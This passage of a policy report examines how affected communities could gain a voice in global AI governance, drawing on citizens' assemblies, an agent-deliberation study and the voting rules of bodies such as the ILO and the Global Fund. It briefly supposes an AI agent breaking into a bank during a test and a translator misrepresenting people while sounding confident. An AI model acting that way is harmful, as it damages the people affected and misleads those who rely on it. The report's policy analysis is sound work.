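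Each of these designs has different weaknesses. Online tools can reach many people but give them little time to learn. Local dialogues allow more time, but their results are hard to combine. Citizens who review a meeting can react to real proposals, but usually too late to change them. Rapporteurs hear the arguments as officials make them, but only a few can take part. The Citizens' Track links local dialogues to a transnational assembly, so it depends less on any one method. However, it costs more and needs more people to cooperate.

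Funding is a serious problem. According to Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026), the next steps had no dedicated budget at the end of July 2026, although the organisers hoped that hundreds of community assemblies would feed into the next Dialogue. If 200 assemblies each paid 30 people $40 a day for two days, the payments would come to $480,000, before facilitators, interpreters and meals.

The organisers also need officials to agree to the docking points, and the UN hasn't announced any for 2027. The organisers held a design session in Geneva during a one-day meeting on AI governance. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that 180 people attended that meeting, including 70 from civil society and 19 from governments.

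### Two climate assemblies

The idea of using citizens' assemblies to influence global decisions on AI comes largely from climate policy. In 2021, organisers of the Global Assembly used a lottery to choose 100 people who matched the world's population by age, gender, ethnicity and income, according to *Global Assembly demands climate action*. The assembly's process plans record that 98 people joined 20 online sessions totalling 68 hours, with a support team of more than 50. The participants discussed how humanity should address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively.

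Members read out their declaration at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, on 1 November. The assembly's last session was on 18 December, five weeks after the conference closed, so even a very receptive government at the conference could not have used what members worked out in those last weeks.

The declaration was also vague. In *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) object that it contained seven general one-sentence statements, such as a call for everyone to affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement. They find it hard to identify any concrete effect beyond a worthwhile experience for the members. They argue for local assemblies instead, so they have some reason to be harsh, but a negotiator who already supported the Paris Agreement would have learned little from being told to affirm it.

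*Evaluation of the Global Assembly*, by Curato and Chalaye, is more positive about the assembly's design and highlights its new ways of including people. It also reports logistical difficulties, problems with representation and diversity, and a need for stronger links to policymaking.

*A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Mellier and Wilson, 2023) proposes making the assembly permanent. This could solve the timing problem, because a standing assembly can begin work before governments settle their agenda. Rich Wilson later co-wrote the white paper on the Citizens' Track for AI.

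Brazil took up the idea when it hosted COP30. PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025), a press release dated 20 November, promises ordinary citizens a "direct, formal role" through thousands of community assemblies and a permanent global one. The global assembly again had 100 members, chosen by lottery, who spent more than 40 hours learning about climate and food before making policy recommendations.

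The assembly's finished recommendations also can't have changed what governments agreed at COP30, because its transnational sessions had only just ended when Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) described it in March 2026, four months after the summit. Global Citizens' Assembly's *People in the Lead* explains that the organisers hoped it would report back at the Bonn climate talks and at COP31. An invitation to report back is a gain, but it doesn't oblige governments to respond, and each COP has a new presidency that may care less about citizens than Brazil did.

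### Assemblies and panels on AI

The People's Panel on AI was much smaller and faster. Over four days around the time of the 2023 Bletchley summit, members of the public watched webcasts, went to fringe events and questioned experts who had attended the summit. They then wrote recommendations. Organisers also set up a "Hopes and Fears Lab", where experts and members of the public had short, informal conversations.

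Davies writes that the Panel produced nuanced recommendations and that its questions helped experts see what worried the public. He led the project, so he has an interest in its success, but his claim about the recommendations is easy to believe. The Panel is much less likely to have affected the summit's declaration, because governments published it on the first of the summit's two days, before the Panel had finished its work.

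The best example of an effect on policy comes from British schools. In 2025 the Department for Education commissioned a dialogue on generative AI, and teachers used a toolkit to run discussions in their own classrooms. More than 1,000 students contributed over six weeks, and many wanted to protect their relationships with teachers. According to Davies, the dialogue led to changes in the government's standards for generative AI in schools. His organisation worked on this project too, and nobody outside it seems to have checked the claim. The department had requested the dialogue and had the power to change the standards, two advantages that no global assembly has had.

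There is much less evidence from assemblies on AI in the Global South. The PAVE Case Book, compiled by the researchers behind the Citizens' Track, covers more than 80 participatory exercises on AI over five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. The average exercise had about 2,500 participants, far more than a citizens' assembly can hold, so most of these people must have taken part in less intensive exercises.

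India and Chile provide examples of wider participation, though neither is a citizens' assembly that reached an international body. In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab was preparing an online dialogue in which thousands of people in India and the United States would discuss AI agents in small groups and answer polls about them. José Antonio Guridi Bustos has worked on public engagement with Chile's AI policy and presented that work at the March 2026 meeting. DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes citizens' assemblies, has studied African examples in Mali, Malawi and The Gambia.

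Stanford ran its dialogue with several technology companies. Davies and Colom think industry could help fund citizens' input, but warn that it could also co-opt the process. A company that pays for a dialogue might ask participants when an AI agent should request permission to spend someone's money, but it is less likely to ask whether the agent should be released at all.

### A community too small for the lottery

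About 8 million people speak Tigrinya, or roughly 0.1% of humanity. If organisers choose 100 people entirely at random from the world's population, the chance that at least one of them speaks Tigrinya is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$$

or about 9.5%. More than nine times out of ten, an assembly on medical translation would include nobody who speaks the language in which a machine turned antibiotics into insecticides. The assembly would need about 3,000 members to have a 95% chance of including one.

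Regional quotas hardly improve a small language group's chance of being represented. Africa would get about 19 seats in a 100-seat assembly, and Tigrinya speakers are about 0.5% of Africans, so the chance that one of them gets a seat is still roughly one in ten.

Organisers could instead reserve seats for small communities. If ten communities the size of the Tigrinya speakers each had one seat in a 100-seat assembly, they would hold 10% of the seats while making up 1% of humanity, so each of their members would count about eleven times as much as anyone else. A vote of 52 to 48 would then no longer reliably show what most people in the world would think after hearing the evidence.

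The organisers could limit this drawback by publishing two results, one for the whole assembly and one for the 90 people they chose at random. They would still have to explain why they picked these ten communities out of thousands. And one Tigrinya speaker, perhaps a student in Addis Ababa, can't show how patients in rural Eritrea would answer.

Local assemblies could give more Tigrinya speakers a chance to take part. Thirty people could meet in northern Ethiopia, discuss the translations in their own language and send the results to the transnational assembly. Its 100 members would still be a random sample, so the local assemblies wouldn't distort their vote.

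The uneven spread of local assemblies distorts what members of a transnational assembly hear, because local assemblies take place where somebody has the money, time and political freedom to organise them. In 2021, anyone anywhere could run a community assembly with a do-it-yourself toolkit, according to the Global Assembly's executive summary. This is admirably open, but a well-funded charity could run 30 assemblies in one country while Eritrea had none, so adding up their votes would make no sense. The transnational assembly should treat local results as evidence and give weight to a serious problem even if only one group reports it.

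A combination would probably work best. Organisers could fill most seats by random selection, reserve a few for communities with a large stake in that year's question, and pay for local assemblies where nobody has volunteered to run one.

### Can AI agents take part for people?

Another proposed remedy is to let AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. This would remove the need for visas and childcare, and thousands of agents could take part at once. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 746 people in the United States. Nearly all the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, which develops frontier models and could benefit from a cheap way to consult the public.

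Each participant went through three processes in random order and divided a budget among four AI safety priorities in each. On privacy, for example, they could give money to consent for the use of personal data or to limits on government surveillance. The processes were:

- **Direct discussion:** the participant debated with four AI agents that played other people.
- **Pluralistic agents:** an agent interviewed the participant and then argued for her in a debate with other agents.
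- **Single AI, the baseline:** one model interviewed the participant, read four invented interviews and wrote the policy alone.

When participants compared the three directly, they gave direct discussion an average of 7.6 out of 10, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI baseline 6.1. The headline result is that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the baseline and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% is the highest of the three satisfaction figures and comes from a questionnaire on which agents beat the baseline by 0.26 standard deviations and direct discussion beat it by 0.38. The same calculation gives about 58% for the direct comparison and only 40% for the ratings made during the discussions. Agents did better than the baseline on every measure.

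The baseline was also easy to beat, and no participant deliberated with another person. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among people, but they were guessing about something they hadn't tried. The study therefore can't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly.

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 budget debates in which agents represented simulated people. Agents had more influence over the final budget if they were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less, or if they spoke later. Influence also varied by model, with Claude Opus 5 the most influential and Mistral Large the least. A rich participant could therefore gain influence by paying for a better agent, or by learning how to instruct it. Among the human participants, 80% were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

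The participants were Americans who answer surveys online, and Anthis and colleagues call for studies of people outside the West and people who don't use survey platforms. Agents might do worst for the people assemblies most often miss. For example, an agent that speaks poor Tigrinya would interview people poorly and could then misrepresent their answers while sounding confident.

Direct discussion also changed participants' own budgets more, by an average of 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9 for agents. The difference is small, but it suggests that agents can't replace discussion, because people change their minds when they hear an argument. An agent that works from an earlier interview can't show how the person it represents would have reacted.

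Even a perfect prediction of a community's views would not authorise anyone to act for it, just as knowing exactly how a woman will vote gives no one the right to cast her vote. Simulated people can't authorise an agent, object to the result or dismiss the agent, so when simulated members of a community approve a policy, the real community has not agreed to it.

An agent instructed by a real person is a harder case. The person could authorise it much as shareholders authorise a proxy, if she knew what it would decide, could read what it said and could withdraw it. Anthis and colleagues hope that agents could also discuss confidential information that companies and governments can't share with the public, but she could hardly hold her agent to account for a debate she isn't allowed to read.

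They recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, similarly holds that AI can never substitute for citizen participation. Assembly organisers could still use simulated people to test a question or briefing before real members see it, as long as they don't report the answers as anyone's views.

### Would local AI councils do better?

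Governments could give communities power over AI locally instead of including them in a global process. The 2025 paper *Position* argues for this approach, which it calls a "Right to AI". It treats AI as infrastructure, like a city's streets or schools, and proposes local AI councils, public audits and cooperatively managed data.

The paper ranks arrangements for public participation on a ladder with four tiers. On the bottom tier, people are consumers who can fill in a feedback form. On the second, companies take limited advice but keep control. On the third, governments set the rules and consult the public. On the top tier, citizens have considerable authority of their own, for example through assemblies that oversee how institutions deploy and audit AI systems. The People's Panel was well below the top tier because its members could only advise.

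A local council could have real power over some decisions. If a city runs clinics, its council could refuse a translation tool that fails in a local language, and if the city controls planning, the council could set conditions for a data centre. Verhulst and Chwalisz favour local engagement for similar reasons and cite a database with 153 examples of local AI governance. They argue that a global assembly has no public authority "with teeth" to carry out its recommendations.

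They are right about the global assembly, but a local council can't fill the gap. If an AI agent that a company is testing in California breaks into a bank in Barbados, nobody in Barbados chose to deploy it, so a council in Bridgetown has no decision to make. The council also can't choose what the Network tests or delay the release of a frontier model.

Councils could have more influence by acting together. If 50 cities refused to buy a medical translation tool until its developer published error rates for each language, the developer would have a commercial reason to publish them, and patients elsewhere could benefit too. This approach relies on cities' buying power, so it does little about a dangerous model that no city wants to buy.

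Verhulst and Chwalisz also suggest citizens' assemblies for EU policy. This may be the most promising way to influence frontier developers, because EU law already binds them. The European Commission could ask an assembly a question before it revises the rules, and commit to replying in writing. Most members would be Europeans, but the Commission could reserve some places for people in countries that depend on the same models, including Barbados.

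## What seats, votes and complaint rights do other international bodies give?

A few older international bodies let outsiders do more than advise. Workers vote on labour treaties, people living with HIV vote on health grants, and villagers can bring complaints against the World Bank. Five of these arrangements have run long enough to show what seats, votes and complaint rights achieve in practice.

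| Body | Who chooses the outsiders | Who pays for them | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization (ILO) conference | Governments, in agreement with unions and employers' organisations | Their governments | Vote; workers hold a quarter of the votes |
| Global Fund board | Each constituency chooses its own | Partly the Fund | Vote, and block a decision with one ally |
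| UNAIDS board | The NGO delegation, with the board's approval | Mainly UNAIDS | Speak but not vote |
| UN climate convention's Facilitative Working Group | Indigenous peoples in seven regions | The climate secretariat, when it has the money | Accept or refuse a work plan |
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Complainants put themselves forward | Complainants bear their own costs, and the Bank pays the Panel | Start an inquiry |

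### Workers at the ILO

The ILO is the UN agency that sets labour standards. Each member country sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. They vote individually, so a worker delegate can vote against her own government.

Governments nominate all four delegates, but the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* requires them to choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations. If a government sends an employer but no worker, the employer cannot vote. The conference can also refuse, by two thirds of the votes cast, to admit a delegate whom a government has nominated improperly (Overheid.nl, 2015).

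At the International Labour Organization's conference, governments hold 50 of every 100 votes, employers 25 and workers 25. Adopting a new labour treaty, called a convention, takes two thirds of the votes cast, or 67 if everyone votes. Workers need nine government votes to block a convention, because blocking takes 34 votes. To pass one that every employer opposes, they need 42 government votes.

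At the International Labour Conference, abstaining can be a more effective way to block a measure than voting against it. A vote is valid only if the votes for and against add up to at least half the number of delegates attending, and abstentions don't count toward that total. In 2005, a convention on work in fishing received 288 votes for and 8 against, but failed because the total was one short of the 297 required. Most employer delegates had abstained. The conference adopted a new version two years later.

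Employers have also got their way without a vote. Each year a conference committee examines a short list of governments accused of breaking conventions, but employers and workers must first agree on the list. In 2012 the employers refused, because the ILO's experts had interpreted a convention on freedom of association as including a right to strike. The committee examined no countries that year. Workers had a quarter of the votes but could not use them against a refusal to negotiate. La Hovary (2015), in *A Challenging Ménage à Trois?*, sees the dispute as evidence that the balance of power between the two groups was changing. The ILO's Governing Body referred the question to the International Court of Justice only in November 2023, over the employers' objections. *Who Decides?* (2019) observes that official organisation charts often leave out power relationships, and the 2012 dispute is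 an example.

The Kenyan data workers who went to Geneva in June 2026 would find it hard to get one of these votes. Kenya's worker delegate normally comes from the country's main trade union federation, and the Data Labelers Association isn't a registered union. One of its members could attend as an adviser, but the ILO constitution lets advisers speak only when their delegate asks and the conference president allows it. Unions, but not individual workers, can also file a complaint that a government has broken a convention it ratified.

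### The Global Fund's three seats

The Global Fund pays for programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. In February 2026 its board approved $10.78 billion for countries to spend from 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Global Fund Board Welcomes Final Eighth Replenishment Outcome of U.S.$12.64 Billion* (2026).

The Global Fund's board has 20 votes in two groups of ten. The donor group has eight seats for donor governments, one for companies and one for private foundations. The implementer group has seven seats for developing countries, one for NGOs from developing countries, one for NGOs from developed countries, and one that the Fund's *Constituencies* calls "Communities". The holder of the Communities seat must be living with HIV or come from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria.

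Under the Global Fund's bylaws (2022), a motion passes only if two thirds of the members present in each voting group vote for it. A Global Fund board paper (2026) confirms that this rule still applied in February 2026. If all ten members of the implementer group attend, seven must vote yes, so four can block a motion. The two NGO seats and the Communities seat can therefore block a motion only if at least one government joins them.

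One ally out of seven shouldn't be hard to find. If each government had only a one in four chance of sharing an objection, and they made up their minds independently, the chance of getting at least one would be

$$1 - 0.75^7 \approx 0.87$$

Governments influence each other, so the real figure could be lower. If two governments stayed away, six of the remaining eight members would have to vote yes, so the holders of the three seats could block the motion by themselves.

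The board can also act on a "no-objection" basis, which means a motion passes unless enough members object. Usually four objections from one group stop it. But a motion to refuse funding, which may be the kind communities most need to block, passes unless four members of each group object. To save a grant, communities therefore need a government and four donors to object with them.

The rules for choosing the Fund's executive director weaken it further. If the final vote deadlocks, the board lowers the threshold in steps until the candidate has enough votes.

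| Decision, with all 20 members present | Votes needed to block | Allies the three seats need |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motion | 4 implementers | 1 |
| Refusal of funding, on a no-objection basis | 4 implementers and 4 donors | 5 |
| Executive director, after one deadlock | 5 implementers | 2 |
| Executive director, after two deadlocks | 7 on the whole board | 4 |
| Executive director, after three deadlocks | 10 on the whole board | 7 |

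At the last step, the ten donors could appoint a director with the support of one implementer. Members vote on the director by secret ballot, which protects delegates from donor pressure but also prevents people living with HIV from checking how their own representative voted.

The three seats can block a motion much more easily than they can pass one, which takes the support of four governments and seven donors. Nor can a vote raise money that donors haven't pledged. The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026) reports that the Fund had $12.68 billion, against an estimated need of $18 billion, and that 61 disease programmes in 35 countries would receive their last grants in the next cycle.

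### The 2021 strategy vote

The community seats helped shape the Fund's 2021 strategy, which Campbell White (2021) followed through several drafts in *Global Fund Extraordinary Board Meeting Approves Revised Strategy Framework*. Some constituencies rejected an early draft because it ranked preparing for pandemics above communities. The next draft put people and communities in the primary goal and added objectives on communities, equity, gender and rights. In the final version, the board also accepted a small amendment from the Communities seat, which removed the words "for health" from an objective on raising money.

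This is better evidence of influence than anything from the AI summits, because the drafts changed in the direction the objectors asked for, and Campbell White attributes the revision to their objections. The final change in wording matters much less, since the board's leaders accepted it partly because it didn't alter the strategy's intent.

The delegations holding the two seats for African governments were less successful. The night before the vote, they proposed amendments that would have recognised the role of governments and given health systems their own funding. They had missed the deadline, and the board voted not to discuss the amendments. Both delegations then voted against the strategy, but it passed. In Aidspan's *Why the African Constituencies Voted No for the Global Fund Strategy Framework* (2021), they complained that the board had overlooked points they had been making for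 months.

The African governments were two votes short of blocking the strategy. The three NGO and community seats could have supplied those votes, but the governments' main complaint was that the strategy contained too little about governments, and they argued that civil society "cannot replace governments". Groups with enough combined votes to block a decision may therefore still find it hard to act together. This is an awkward result for a board that is supposed to give affected people power, because Africa receives most of the Fund's money. The governments, elected or not, had much larger constituencies than the community delegates, but it isn't obvious which better represented a patient in Burkina Faso.

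### Are the Global Fund's votes really equal?

Morrow Sodali's *The Global Fund 2023-24 Governance Performance Assessment* (2024), which the Fund commissioned, found the board broadly effective. Donors and implementers both felt able to take part in decisions. But donors usually have whole teams to read board papers and draft statements, while implementers usually don't, even with money from the Fund.

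The survey behind that assessment asked 128 respondents to score statements from −2 to 2. The highest score, 1.31, went to "My constituency effectively contributes and participates in Board meetings." The lowest, 0.07, went to the statement that members put the Fund's interests above those of their constituencies. People tend to rate their own side generously, so the first score is weak evidence of whether anyone listened.

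Lambin, Yeates and colleagues (2025) are more critical in *Legitimacy in 21st-Century Polylateralism*. They compared the Global Fund with two other health funds and concluded that all three meet technical standards but fall short on democratic legitimacy and fairness, largely because financiers and partners from the global North have so much influence on their boards. They interviewed eight current or former fund officials and seven outside experts, so this study isn't a survey of patients' opinions either.

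A donor and a person living with HIV each have one vote, but the donor can also give less money next time, so equal votes reduce the donor's advantage without removing it.

Shrinking budgets now threaten the arrangement. The Global Fund's *Governance Effectiveness* (2026), a paper for the July board meeting, mentions reduced funding for constituencies and suggests sending smaller delegations, with more people joining online. It warns of a "dilution of implementer voice". It also records that board members had discussed reconsidering the division between donors and implementers. The holders of the three seats should oppose removing that division, because on a single board of 20 with the same two-thirds rule, blocking a decision would take seven votes, and they would need four allies instead of one.

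Communities also need to know what their delegates do. GFAN (2025), a network of Global Fund advocates, warned that its report on the May 2025 board meeting would contain less detail than earlier ones.

### The UNAIDS delegation, which can't vote

UNAIDS coordinates the UN's work on HIV. Its board has 22 voting member states and five non-voting NGO delegates from different regions. The NGO delegation recruits new members through open applications, and the board approves its choices.

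UNAIDS nearly closed in 2026, after the UN secretary-general proposed shutting it by the end of that year. In December 2025 his deputy, Amina Mohammed, told its board that she had met the NGO delegation, among others, and that their experience was shaping the UN's thinking. These meetings had evidently not changed the plan, since she also said, according to the United Nations' *Deputy Secretary-General, Addressing UNAIDS Programme Coordination Board, Highlights Transition Strategy*, that the discussions had left her increasingly reassured about it.

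On 26 October 2026 the UNAIDS board unanimously rejected closure and chose to restructure the programme. allAfrica's *UN Board Rejects Plan to Phase Out UNAIDS, Opts for Reforms* (2026) reports that the executive director, Winnie Byanyima, thanked civil society groups and activists along with governments and donors. The NGOs had campaigned for this result, but so had many governments with votes. Nobody has shown that the board would have decided differently without the NGO delegation.

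The delegation gained the power to nominate two community representatives to the team that plans the transition. The board will also keep its inclusive structure, according to Radio Generation's *UNAIDS board rules out shutdown, pledges continued HIV support* (2026).

UNAIDS survives, but its secretariat has shrunk from 608 staff to 294, according to UA.News' *UNAIDS board rejects winding down programme, backs transformation* (2026). A seat on the board couldn't prevent that reduction, and a vote probably couldn't have either.

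### Half the seats for Indigenous peoples

A 14-member Facilitative Working Group runs the UN climate convention's Local Communities and Indigenous Peoples Platform. Governments fill seven seats and Indigenous peoples fill the other seven, one for each of the regions the UN uses for Indigenous representation. Indigenous organisations choose their members through their own procedures, as the UN Declaration on their rights requires. Each half supplies one co-chair.

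The group works by consensus, so any member can hold up a decision. This is the strongest voting position in the table above. But the group decides only what the platform does, such as which workshops to hold and how to exchange knowledge, and its work plans then go to governments for approval.

The group has had some success within those limits. It drafted the platform's work plans, and governments adopted them at successive climate conferences. But governments negotiated the rules for international carbon markets, agreed in Glasgow in 2021, in a separate process where the group had no such role, so holding seven of its 14 seats didn't help Indigenous representatives there. Indigenous organisations wanted the rules to require free, prior and informed consent for projects on their land, and the final text didn't include that requirement.

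The 2018 founding decision also included plans for at least three seats for local communities that aren't Indigenous, but the group started work without them. Indigenous peoples already had regional caucuses that could choose representatives, while "local communities" had no comparable organisation and no agreed definition. Anyone who reserves a seat for "communities affected by AI" will face the same problem.

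### A complaint to the World Bank

The World Bank's board created the Inspection Panel in 1993, after protests over the Narmada dam in India. The Panel has three members, whom the board appoints and who may never work for the Bank again. Under the rules as the board revised them in 2020, a complaint goes through these steps:

1. **Filing.** Two or more people complain that a Bank project has harmed them, or is likely to, because the Bank broke its own policies. They must have raised the problem with Bank staff first. They can write in their own language and ask the Panel to keep their names secret.
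2. **Registration.** The Panel has 15 working days to decide whether to register the complaint.
3. **The Bank's reply.** Management has 21 working days to respond.
4. **Recommendation.** The Panel usually visits the area, and has another 21 working days to recommend for or against an investigation. The board normally accepts its advice.
5. **Mediation.** The complainants and the borrowing government can try to settle the dispute, for up to 18 months. If either side refuses or the talks fail, the investigation goes ahead.
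6. **Investigation and remedy.** The Panel reports its findings to the board. Management proposes an action plan, and the board decides whether to approve it.

The first four steps take less than three months. With mediation, complainants could still wait nearly two years before an investigation begins.

A road project in Uganda shows what a complaint can achieve. In late 2014, people in and around Bigodi, in western Uganda, complained with help from a local charity, Joy for Children. They said that construction workers had sexually abused girls, among other harms. The World Bank cancelled its funding in December 2015. In 2016, an investigation by its Inspection Panel found serious failures in how the Bank had prepared and supervised the project. The Bank helped to pay for support for the girls. The Bank also tightened its rules on sexual violence by contractors' workers, which may protect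 people near many other projects.

The complaint had large effects, but the Panel ordered none of them. It can't stop a project, award compensation or punish a contractor. It examines only whether the Bank followed its own policies, and it can't take a complaint once a project has been closed for more than 15 months. In its first 25 years it received about 130 complaints, or roughly five a year, which is very few for an institution that lends all over the world. It investigated about a quarter of them. Some people probably had nothing to complain about, but many must not have heard of the Panel or known that the Bank was paying for the project.

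The Panel's influence also depends on the borrower wanting the Bank's money. In 2000, after a critical Panel report, China gave up a $40 million loan for resettling farmers in an area of Qinghai province where Tibetans lived, and said it would pay for the project itself. The complainants' success against the Bank gave them no case against China.

### Which features could transfer to AI?

The easiest features to copy are the rules on choosing and supporting delegates. An AI body could let unions, patient groups and Indigenous peoples choose their own representatives, as the Global Fund does, and let others challenge a bad nomination, as the ILO does. It could also pay someone to read the papers and consult members at home, which Morrow Sodali's findings suggest would help more than paying for more travel. None of this requires a treaty, but the groups must be organised enough to choose someone.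 Data workers in Nairobi are approaching that point, while patients who depend on a bad translation tool mostly don't know each other.

Workers represented in the ILO can also strike, and employers and governments need their cooperation every day. AI users lack this leverage, since a developer loses very little if a few thousand Tigrinya speakers stop using its chatbot.

A blocking vote is harder to transfer to AI, because it would protect affected communities only if developers needed approval to release a model. If the Global Fund's board blocks a grant, the Fund keeps the money. AI developers currently need no international body's permission to release a model, so a blocked decision would leave them free to go ahead. In a body that had to vote before restricting a model, four objectors could prevent the restriction, and they could be governments that want the developer's investment.

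Money could provide some of that power. If a development bank or a group of health ministries bought medical AI and gave patients' groups three of ten votes under a two-thirds rule, those groups could block a purchase with one ally, much as they can at the Global Fund. But like a boycott by cities, this would do little about a dangerous model that none of the buyers wants.

People who complain to the Inspection Panel can usually identify a project at a known site, an institution responsible for it, and written rules that the institution may have broken, all of which the procedure requires. AI harms often lack at least one of these. A Barbadian bank customer who loses her savings may never learn whose AI agent broke in. If she does, she still has to find a rule that the company broke, and a voluntary safety framework may be so vague that almost any conduct complies with it. Three months of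 preliminary steps is also a long time when developers replace their models every few months.

Planned tests of AI agents are the best place to start with a complaints procedure, because they most resemble a project at a known site. The developer knows when the test ran and which systems it was supposed to reach, and it can keep logs. A participating safety institute could make its cooperation conditional on a complaints procedure with deadlines for replies and investigators who don't work for the company or the institute. The bank's customer and one of her neighbours could then file a complaint together. Someone with power over the developer would still need to act on the findings, as the World Bank's board does in the Bank's own complaints process.

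Some people harmed by AI may already be able to complain to an existing international body. If a World Bank loan pays for a clinic's translation tool and the tool harms patients, two of them can complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel, provided they can show that the Bank broke its own policies.

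## How could a new body overseeing frontier AI include affected communities?

It is easier to write seats and complaint rights into a new institution than to add them to an old one, and several governments now want a new institution for frontier AI. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched their Call for Control at the UN in New York on 21 September 2026. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories call for three things:

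1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
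3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The Call is not binding. As Hindustan Times (2026) notes, it doesn't create an agency or specify the thresholds.

For a country like Barbados, the promise of access to expertise in every region is probably the most useful part. It could mean a regional testing laboratory, or only a phone contact at Britain's AI Security Institute. Even a generous version would give countries the results of trusted evaluations, but not necessarily a say in what evaluators look for. Liz Orembo thinks African countries lack that say.

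The signatories don't mention communities, workers, Indigenous peoples or civil society organisations. They write that "industry, governments and society must act now", but the institution they have in mind would convene only states. The text is short, so the omission doesn't show that they oppose wider participation. But diplomats often start negotiations from existing wording, and anyone who wants a role for communities will have to get it added.

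### Who signed, and what followed?

The Finnish president's page of 21 September lists 22 signatories, representing the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. By 20 November, the signatories were 32 states and the Commission.

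None of the first 20 countries was in Latin America or the Caribbean. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing at first, so the launch had little support from the governments with the most power over frontier developers.

Some of those governments joined a follow-up meeting in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Call as groundwork and lists nine government signatories, including Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The US treasury secretary took part, but the United States didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

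Civil society representatives also attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but the Dutch government's list of signatories contains only governments and companies. The AI summits had the same gap between attendance and influence.

Three parts of the declaration could still help affected people. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a shared public repository. The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, including "employees and other relevant stakeholders", to report systemic risks. They also recognised that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

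The Barbadian bank customer might benefit from the third of these, but one woman's lost savings fall well short of large-scale damage. A data worker in Nairobi might want to use a whistleblower channel, but Kenya isn't on the Paris list, even though it signed the Call.

Some campaigners think a new body is the wrong priority. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that politicians are losing control of companies rather than of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years to negotiate. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws now, with prison for executives or fines in the billions.

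He is right about the speed, and enforcement in Brussels could protect people far beyond Europe if it changed how developers test their agents. But those people would still depend on authorities they can't vote out or petition. Governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate a new body.

### The South African and Indian proposals

About a week before the Call, South African President Cyril Ramaphosa proposed a different institution at the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of eleven countries that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. He wants BRICS to set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. According to ITWeb, he would back this with principles of human control, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, stronger safeguards as capabilities grow, and "simultaneous investment in sovereign AI capacity" for developing economies.

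iAfrica sees the investment as what sets his plan apart from most proposals on frontier safety, because developing countries would get the means to build AI as well as rules about it. It also goes further than the Call, whose signatories offer access to expertise but no money. Ramaphosa signed the Call too, so he evidently doesn't see the two as rivals.

A BRICS mechanism would bring in China and India, and the group's development bank, which launched a $5 billion fund for AI infrastructure in 2025, could help pay for it. But its evaluators would need access to models, and American companies have little reason to give a body that includes China and Russia early access to their most capable ones. The mechanism might have to start with Chinese models and models that anyone can download.

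South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 after the reference list turned out to contain fabricated academic citations. As iAfrica points out, a country that asks for mandatory incident reporting abroad will have to explain what it requires at home.

"Sovereign capacity" belongs to a state. A government could spend the money on a data centre that raises water and electricity bills for people living nearby, and nothing in the reported proposal gives those people a say.

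Indian proposals put more emphasis on who governs. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, urged developing countries to use their existing groupings to keep their concerns from being "deprioritised", Outlook India reported. In *BRICS Summit is a moment for India*, Sunil Mehta, a former bank chairman, and Richa Roy, a lawyer, propose an institution. They write in a personal capacity, so their proposal isn't Indian government policy.

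A proposed International Institute for Regulatory Development would study how risks from AI, finance and climate change spread, collect examples of what has worked, and help to set standards. India would host it and G20 countries could join, but BRICS would not own it. Its governance would be weighted to reflect "where growth and users are".

That formula would help India far more than Barbados. If votes followed population, a rough stand-in for users, India would have about 5,000 votes for every one Barbados had. The International Monetary Fund reduces a similar imbalance by giving each member an equal number of basic votes before adding more for economic size. An AI body could do the same, but small countries would still have very little power unless the basic votes made up a large share of the total.

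China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) prefer a system centred on the UN. Such a system would suit small states better if it kept the General Assembly's rule of one vote per country.

### What copying the nuclear agency would mean

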